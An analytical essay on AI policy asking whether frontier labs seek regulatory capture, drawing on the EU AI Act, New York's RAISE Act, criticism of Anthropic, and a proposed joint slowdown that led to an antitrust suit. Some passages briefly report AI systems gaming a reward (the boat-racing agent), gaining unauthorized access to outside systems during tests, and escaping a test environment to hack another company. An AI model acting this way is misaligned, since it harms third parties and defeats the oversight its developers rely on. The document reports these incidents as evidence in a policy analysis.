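- define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
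- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The fact that a company benefits from a rule doesn't prove regulatory capture, since almost every rule leaves somebody better off. A motive to influence the rule is a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof either.

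Carpenter and Moss apply the same caution to a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected the railroads to capture their regulator, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that they had. Anthropic's leaked draft bill is limited in the same way, because it shows what a company proposed and not what Congress did.

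Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is the U.S. case that comes closest to meeting their standard for proving capture, but they say that even there it is hard to prove the airlines caused the Board's policy. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, so failing to prove capture doesn't show that it didn't happen.

They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule less useful, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the rule or replacing it completely.

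### What policy experts feared

Much of the influence on AI policy happens in private, so one way to study it is to ask people who follow it closely. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

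In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider, as a channel of influence. For instance, a developer might persuade officials to put the legal duties on the businesses that use its model. Experts mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in 9.

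Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that companies were trying to build barriers to entry. One said that AI developers had not yet turned their models into a successful business. The other said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs."

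The first reason is out of date, now that OpenAI and Anthropic each earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The second is still sound for frontier models, because compliance costs little compared with training. But a former congressional staffer described a subtler advantage. A large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money to comply and it spends nothing extra.

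The interviews are good evidence of what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, but they can't show how often companies succeeded. The "three of 17" figure counts only interviewees who raised the subject themselves, and others might have agreed if asked. The researchers also found some interviewees through people they knew. Most interviewees didn't think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but very little such policy existed then. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it will be to agree on Carpenter and Moss's first requirement.

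The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around the time of four events, including the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and found 249 cases that fit one of 27 patterns of "corporate capture." The total shows that companies have many ways to influence policy, but it doesn't show which of them changed a rule. The researchers also chose events where companies had unusually strong reasons to lobby.

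### What companies tell regulators in writing

US federal agencies generally have to invite public comments before they make a rule. Some scholars worry that companies exploit this by sending regulators so much technical material that nobody else can keep up, a tactic called information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenters after adjusting for comment length.

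A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. A trade association's comment of the same length cited nearly seven, and one from a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Individuals cited only two or three. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the rate of businesses.

Businesses therefore don't appear to be overwhelming regulators with references. But trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the detailed argument to their associations. The "business" category also includes companies of every kind, so its average is weak evidence about the leading AI labs.

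Counting citations can't show whether a comment changed a rule. Many of the 40 proceedings haven't produced a rule, and Tran and colleagues had no data on the effect of the comments. A lab can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and officials may find that more useful than nine references. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final federal rules in general. Four citations may be enough if officials care mostly about who wrote the comment. The study is evidence against one route to capture, but it doesn't cover lobbying or private meetings.

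### Safety as a reason to regulate and a reason to wait

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are especially open to capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few companies hold much of the power. He worries that powerful organizations will use the rules to enrich themselves unjustly, and he reviews and criticizes proposals for preventing this.

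Metcalf's argument about vulnerability to capture is a good reason to watch these rules closely, but it doesn't show that capture has happened. The same conditions would also help a company that wanted weak rules, because an official who can't test a model will find it hard to contradict a lab that says a strict rule would be premature.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety technology in this second way. Some of it helps them avoid existing laws. For example, a messaging company that encrypts messages so that even it can't read them has no readable text to give investigators. Other safety work helps companies shape future laws. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, which called the immaturity of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should help such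 tests mature. While officials wait for better tests, the labs keep choosing their own, and voluntary promises take the place of law.

Yew and Judge don't claim that the technology fails to protect people. Encryption does keep messages private, and AI testing was immature in 2024. Their theory is therefore hard to test, because a sincere lab and a cynical one would have said the same thing. One check is whether a company drops the argument once the science improves. Amodei did so in 2026 when he called for compulsory testing, though his company's leaked draft was milder than the FRONTIER Act.

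National security can be another argument for delay. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the claim that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race. He quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, which warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." The warning may well have been sincere, but OpenAI used it in that submission to argue for relief from state AI laws.

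### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI such as sorting job applications. It set no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them.

One amendment under discussion in 2022 would have classed an AI system as high-risk if people might mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI opposed the amendment in a paper it sent to EU officials that September, which Time magazine obtained. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model wasn't high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the law, but he withdrew the threat within days.

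The European Parliament's version of the AI Act, adopted in June 2023, gave developers of "foundation models" a separate, shorter list of duties instead of classing general-purpose models as high-risk. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks, involve independent experts in testing, and register their models in an EU database. These duties applied to developers of every size, including those that released open-weight models.

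Mistral, a Paris startup founded that spring, then argued that the law should regulate products, not the underlying models. Its co-founder Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Industry also had good access to the European Commission. Wei and colleagues cite a figure that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry.

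Negotiators reached a deal in December that rejected the three governments' main request. The final law has binding duties for all general-purpose models and fines for breaking them. But the negotiators limited compulsory risk assessment and testing to models that pose systemic risk, and they excused smaller open-weight models from most of the documentation. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to widen the open-source exemption and raise the compute threshold. The law includes an open-source exemption, but it sets the compute threshold at 10^25 operations, low enough to cover Mistral's largest models.

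The EU's final rules are stricter than the Commission's first draft for everyone who develops a general-purpose model, but weaker than Parliament's text for most developers. Small developers gained the most from the changes to Parliament's text, while the leading labs kept the heaviest duties.

The evidence of OpenAI's role comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, because a document records the company's request and Parliament's text matched it. But legislators may have had their own doubts about the amendment, which would have treated a chatbot that writes party invitations as high-risk. Dropping the amendment was arguably good for the public.

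Mistral's intentions were just as clear, but the French and German governments also wanted AI companies of their own and might have resisted strict rules without any lobbying. Mistral was also a new entrant, only a few months old and with a former minister to speak for it, whereas critics of capture usually picture the influential company as an incumbent. Both Mistral and OpenAI wanted weaker rules. Two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the European Parliament complained that its campaign for a European champion had also helped a large American company.

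### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and the amended text followed in early 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describe the changes.

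| Provision | Earlier versions | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the model creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | None |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Heavier duties apply to | Developers with large computing costs | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

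Every change in the table weakened the law for at least some developers, but legislators did win some things back. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened the negotiations with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53. The final law kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting safety incidents. It also created a state office to oversee AI developers, and its fines for repeat violations are higher than the flat $1 million Hochul reportedly preferred.

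There is less evidence of what companies asked for in New York than in Europe. A news report, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, says Hochul proposed scaling back the bill after the technology industry lobbied. The AI Alliance and Engine had publicly attacked the bill, and legislators removed the ban on risky releases. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2025 that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies, and legislators cut the fines by 90%. No published account seems to connect the removal of the audit requirement to a particular company's request.

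Hochul had another reason to copy California. A week before she signed the bill, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Two large states with nearly the same law are harder to accuse of creating a patchwork of state rules. Legislators also often ask for more than they expect to get, so a bill can lose provisions without regulatory capture.

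The changes did little to protect incumbents from competition. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from 0.025% to 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company with OpenAI's $40 billion, and from 1.7% to 0.17% for a lab with $600 million. Either fine would be negligible for the larger company. The revenue test also freed well-funded labs with few customers from the heavier duties, while OpenAI and Anthropic stayed covered. An incumbent that wanted to burden its challengers would have fought to keep the earlier version. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law when Hochul signed it.

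### Weaker rules, but no proof of capture

The evidence points much more strongly to corrosive capture than to classic capture. In Brussels and in New York, companies asked for weaker rules and got part of what they wanted. Neither case shows an incumbent obtaining a stricter rule that kept out entrants. The leading labs do have the advantage that the congressional staffer described, because they already publish most of what the New York law requires. This is the closest thing to classic capture, but the advantage is small.

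Carpenter and Moss offer a reason to expect industry influence to tend to weaken rules. Every company in an industry can support a campaign to lower the industry's costs, but a barrier to entry divides them because some companies lose by it. This helps explain how Google, Meta and startup investors could all oppose SB 1047.

Corrosive capture still isn't proved, and the missing evidence differs by provision. One example is the audit requirement dropped from New York's bill. Under one testable definition of the public interest, a safety check is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs. The New York State Senate's text of the bill as passed defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An audit that costs $1 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a billion-dollar disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Someone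 who thinks audits can do that has a reasonable case that dropping them hurt the public, but can't show which company, if any, got them dropped.

Industry's influence is easier to see in the case of the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which was dropped after groups representing startups and open-source developers openly attacked it. It is less clear that the public lost, because the ban might also have driven useful open-weight models out of New York.

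If either change was capture, it was probably the weak kind. The EU and New York both now have binding rules for frontier developers where they had none before, and the companies' influence seems to have made those rules less demanding.

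## Do some labs warn of catastrophe in order to gain from regulation?

In Brussels and New York, companies mostly tried to weaken AI rules. A lab could still be warning of catastrophe for selfish reasons, because a company can seek protective rules and fail to get them. Critics make this accusation mainly against Anthropic, which warns more loudly than most of its competitors and has supported more regulation.

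### The charge against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

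Sacks was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy (Clark, 2025). The essay compares humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the frightening shapes really are creatures. Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. But his policy request was modest. He wanted the public to demand information from the labs, including details about misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such a disclosure rule gives nobody the power to keep a startup out of the market. Sacks could have made more of Clark's remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

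Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei published a rebuttal the following week, according to Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and is a venture investor like Sacks, took Anthropic's side.

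Eric Miller, a consultant on technology and regulation, made the accusation at more length in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argued that Amodei's proposals would create three barriers to competition. The first was independent testing, which only rich companies could afford and which would also hold back open-weight models. The second was a complex compliance program, which a ten-person startup couldn't staff. The third was export controls on chips. Miller compared the proposals to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

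The argument about open-weight models is the best of the three, because a careful regulator would be slow to approve them. The ten-person startup is a poor example, because Anthropic's framework would exempt it unless it earned or spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The argument about chips is partly inconsistent, because Miller says that export controls led China to build up its own chip industry. That would make them a poor way to crush competition, though a chip shortage may still hold back Chinese labs in the meantime.

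The accusation is serious even if no lab is lying. A lab that honestly fears human extinction could still end up with rules that suit it, because complaints about a startup's legal bills can seem petty next to that danger.

### Three versions of the charge

Critics often confuse three claims: that the labs invented the risk, that they exaggerate it, and that they sincerely believe in it and also profit from warning about it. The evidence would differ depending on which claim is true.

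| Evidence | If the labs invented the risk | If they exaggerate it | If they believe it and also profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' early statements | No concern until they had a market to protect | Milder concern | Similar concern |
| Scientists without a stake | Few agree | Many agree but give lower odds | Many agree |
| Staff in private or on leaving | They call it a sales pitch | They say the public claims go too far | They say the same or worse |
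| Costs | The labs stop warning when it gets expensive | They accept small costs | They accept some large ones |

The last two columns are hard to tell apart because nobody knows the true odds of a catastrophe, so nobody can say how much a lab has overstated them.

### Early warnings

Some founders of AI labs warned of catastrophe before their labs existed. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a lawsuit that aims to stop the labs, collects early warnings. It quotes a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before OpenAI was founded. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, about nine years before he founded xAI.

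Clark recalls a post that he and Amodei published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with nothing to sell. They had trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same targets repeatedly, so it steered the boat in circles there, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Amodei said the boat's behavior illustrated the safety problem, because the agent had pursued the score its developers gave it instead of the result they wanted.

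There is a little private evidence from the same period. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public. It suggests Altman was worried enough that he would have considered stopping AI if he could, but he was already thinking about beating a competitor.

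This nearly rules out the idea that labs invented the risk to get regulation. Other selfish motives remain possible, since a founder who talks about saving the world may find it easier to attract donors and researchers. The complaint also quotes Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would most likely end the world but that "there will be great companies created" first.

### Scientists outside the labs

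A 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The typical respondent said 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of AI (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Some of these researchers work for companies, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. But few respondents would gain from a licensing rule, so the survey is decent evidence that the concern didn't start as a lobbying tactic.

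Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei's own estimate is between 10% and 25%. That is two to five times the survey's main figure, which is consistent with exaggeration. But he may know more than the typical researcher did in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The 25% could also include disasters short of extinction, since he has described it as the chance that things go "really, really badly".

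Scientists without a stake also disagree with him. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of licensing, argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. So independent scientists support taking the danger seriously, but not any particular estimate of how likely it is.

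### What staff say

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood it, he wrote, but were racing to be first because they trusted no one else to be as careful. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry and that he didn't call either company's safety work fake.

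Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and wrote that Anthropic does not yet "have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, added, speaking for himself, that the most senior employees were the most worried. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development.

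A company running a fear campaign for profit would hardly want its head of alignment to say, a few weeks before it offers shares to the public, that it has no plan. Coxon complained that the labs do too little about the danger, whereas someone leaving a cynical campaign would be expected to reveal that the danger was made up.

These statements are better evidence of sincerity than of the danger. Anthropic is known for worrying about AI, so it attracts people who were already worried, and once there they mostly talk to one another.

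### Costs the labs have accepted

Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A district court mostly sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic lost government business that was still open to its competitors, which shows that it will give up revenue for some of its principles, though those principles aren't specifically about extinction.

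Evidence on whether the labs believe their own warnings of catastrophe is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026 after their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. But OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. Anthropic kept to its plans to sell shares (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*), and it has committed to buying $750 billion of computing power.

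It seems odd to build something that you think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Labs usually answer that someone less careful would build it anyway. Suppose a lab's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if they stay in the race and 22% if they leave it to their rivals. By their own estimate, staying makes the world safer, and it also makes them very rich. They therefore have a strong financial motive to believe in the two-point difference, which no outsider can check.

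People who sincerely fear a danger can still favor remedies that benefit themselves. An executive who is afraid of AI, for example, might be most easily persuaded to support rules that his company already follows. This explanation fits the evidence about Anthropic better than the claim that it invented the danger. The bias is also harder to detect than a lie, because the executive doesn't know he has it.

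OpenAI's record is less consistent. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023 but urged Congress to avoid heavy rules two years later, although his company's models had become far more capable. He may have changed his mind about the danger or about what government could do. A company that emphasizes risk when that is useful would also be expected to shift this way. But by 2025 OpenAI was a much larger incumbent with more to protect, so if it were issuing warnings to get protective rules, Altman would be expected to have asked for stricter ones.

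### What a warning earns

Warning of catastrophe is good publicity for an AI product, because a system powerful enough to end the world also sounds powerful enough to be useful to a business. The warnings may also attract investors and researchers who worry about AI risk, and they get executives invited to meetings with legislators. Nobody has measured how large these benefits are. Anthropic's value has risen toward $2 trillion while its leaders talked about extinction, so the warnings haven't frightened investors away, but its fast-growing revenue explains the rise at least as well as the warnings do.

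Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks has almost 70,000 words, more than four times as many as Meta's had. A company that lists a danger in its prospectus is harder to sue if the danger comes true, so its lawyers will want to mention everything. Critics and defenders could therefore both make too much of the warning and the section's length.

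### What a warning costs

The prospectus also says that being known for such views could bring risks such as "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that extra safety testing could make the company less competitive. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that talk of a joint slowdown has already led to an antitrust suit.

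Warning of catastrophe could hurt the labs most through the lawsuit that collected Altman's and Musk's early warnings. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026). The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, and name five such practices, including developing superintelligence. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

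The plaintiffs write that "Defendants are not wrong" about the dangers, and then quote the companies' leaders at length. Courts generally accept a party's own statements as evidence against it, and these statements help show that the companies knew about the danger. The plaintiffs would have had a weaker case without them, but still a case, since their argument begins with the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and hacked another company.

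A judge is unlikely to halt the whole industry, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the suit would halve a $2 trillion company's value amounts to an expected loss of $1 billion. Keeping out the startup in the earlier example, which had $50 million in revenue, would gain an incumbent at most about $5 million a year. A lasting monopoly would be worth far more than either amount, but none of the laws Anthropic has supported comes close to creating one.

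Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that Public Citizen accused dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, of hypocrisy when they signed an open letter about threats from AI. Public Citizen's director of AI policy said in a statement that the industry had fought "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then cried for help. The group believes the warning even though it distrusts the companies, and those positions are consistent.

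### Do warnings let executives run the debate?

Some critics on the left make a related accusation, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that such talk has four effects:

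- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they call for self-regulation;
- it lets companies frame the discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

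They note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear. They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but so are the academics and politicians who signed the same public statement about extinction. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the danger of their products. Wealth and political connections are therefore a simpler explanation for the executives' prominence. As for politicians, Newsom vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks in 2024 and signed several about present problems such as deepfakes.

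Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that there could be some distraction. Their reply is convincing on investment and legislation, but less so on executives, because people who are already powerful can still gain influence from a frightening message. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of industry influence. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation.

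Sacks says the labs warn of catastrophe to get regulation, whereas these critics on the left think they do it to avoid regulation. A lab could try both by asking for mild rules about the distant future and resisting strict ones about the present, but then the warnings wouldn't be part of a plan to keep out startups.

### When a motive matters

A claim isn't false just because the speaker gains from making it. A locksmith profits from warning that houses are easy to break into, but his profit doesn't affect whether they are. If anyone can check the evidence, the speaker's motive hardly matters. For example, other researchers can train an agent on a racing game and see whether it drives in circles instead of finishing the race.

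Motive matters when people have to take a speaker's word for something. Probability theory shows by how much:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it isn't)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI is very dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. A lab that profits from fear would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. Its warning multiplies the odds by 90/80, or 1.125, which raises the chance only to about 11%. A scientist with nothing to gain might give the same warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't, which would raise the chance to 25%. If the warning went against the speaker's interests, the figures might be 30% and 5%, which would raise it to 40%.

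A bad motive can make a warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't push the chance of catastrophe below the initial 10%. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AI is safe because the labs profit from fear. At most, their motive is a reason to ignore what they say and look at other evidence.

The labs often have evidence that nobody else can see, such as unpublished test results. When LeCun accused Anthropic of exploiting its report of an AI-driven cyberattack, outsiders couldn't inspect the company's records to find out who was right. They should have given the report less weight for that reason, whatever they thought of Anthropic.

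The same caution applies when a lab is reassuring. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. A company about to sell shares has a strong motive to say that, and investors can't read the models' logs. An outside evaluator such as METR, which read the messages of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, can make a lab's warnings and reassurances more credible.

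### The critics' own interests

Opponents of regulation also have money at stake. 404 Media and *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) both pointed out that Sacks was a venture capitalist as well as a government adviser. Clark made the same kind of argument in his essay when he said people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is only a tool. They were, but their spending isn't evidence that AI is more than a tool.

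The critics do fairly well on the tests of sincerity. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't run a venture fund, also think that AI needs no drastic regulation, so investors didn't invent that view to protect their portfolios. But investors who campaign against safety rules seldom give up anything by doing so, so their campaigning is weaker evidence that they are sincere. They also have private figures on what compliance costs the companies they own, which they could publish instead of asking legislators to trust them.

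When Sacks blamed Anthropic for regulation that he said was damaging startups, the main law the company had endorsed, SB 53, wouldn't take effect for another two and a half months. It also exempts small companies from its heavier duties. American states enacted at least 145 AI laws in 2025, many more than one company could plausibly have been behind. Some of those laws may well have hurt startups, but Sacks's post gave no evidence that Anthropic was responsible for them.

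## Would an agreed slowdown among the leading labs work as a cartel?

Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking protection through legislation. In September 2026, the chief executives of the leading labs said they wanted to slow down together, which gave the labs' critics a more direct worry.

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to compete less. Its members usually raise prices or sell less, but they can also agree to improve their products more slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

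Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a simple agreement to fix prices or limit output without asking whether its members meant well. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. Safety doesn't easily count as one of those benefits. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A lab that defended a slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would make much the same argument.

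### The proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

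By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders checking that they have, while training continues. He proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives an outside group such as METR the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
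- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Only the second step looks like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay also said certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

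Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a law. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had already been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Hassabis leads.

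On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division for triple damages. Their complaint alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that it doesn't call the safety concerns fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. But Musk's comment that "Dario is right" doesn't commit him to any particular limit, and the complaint contains no internal documents describing one. Lehane's statement is probably more useful to the plaintiffs, though joint work on safety tests would be much easier to defend than joint limits on research.

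### What the critics say

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, believes Amodei is sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that sincerity isn't enough, because Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and he can revise them whenever they hinder the company. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

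He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that would soon apply for a job at Anthropic. If the industry instead paid evaluators the same as its own staff, the evaluators would depend on the companies they were judging. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

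Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which partly answers Karpf's objection. A legal requirement would stop a lab from removing its evaluators after an unfavorable report. It wouldn't settle who pays them, and Karpf is right to press that question.

Other critics object to the antitrust request itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse" and proposes ways to structure safety talks in the meantime. If labs can already talk about safety lawfully, an exemption would mainly protect the conversations that antitrust law exists to prevent. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation and calls Trump a fool for saying none is needed, but opposes having Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

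Conservatives have made the same complaint. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column in The Patriot Post, told the labs to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Few AI proposals have so quickly drawn opposition from both progressive antimonopoly writers and the conservative press, though the two groups agree much less about what should happen instead.

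### How slowing down could pay

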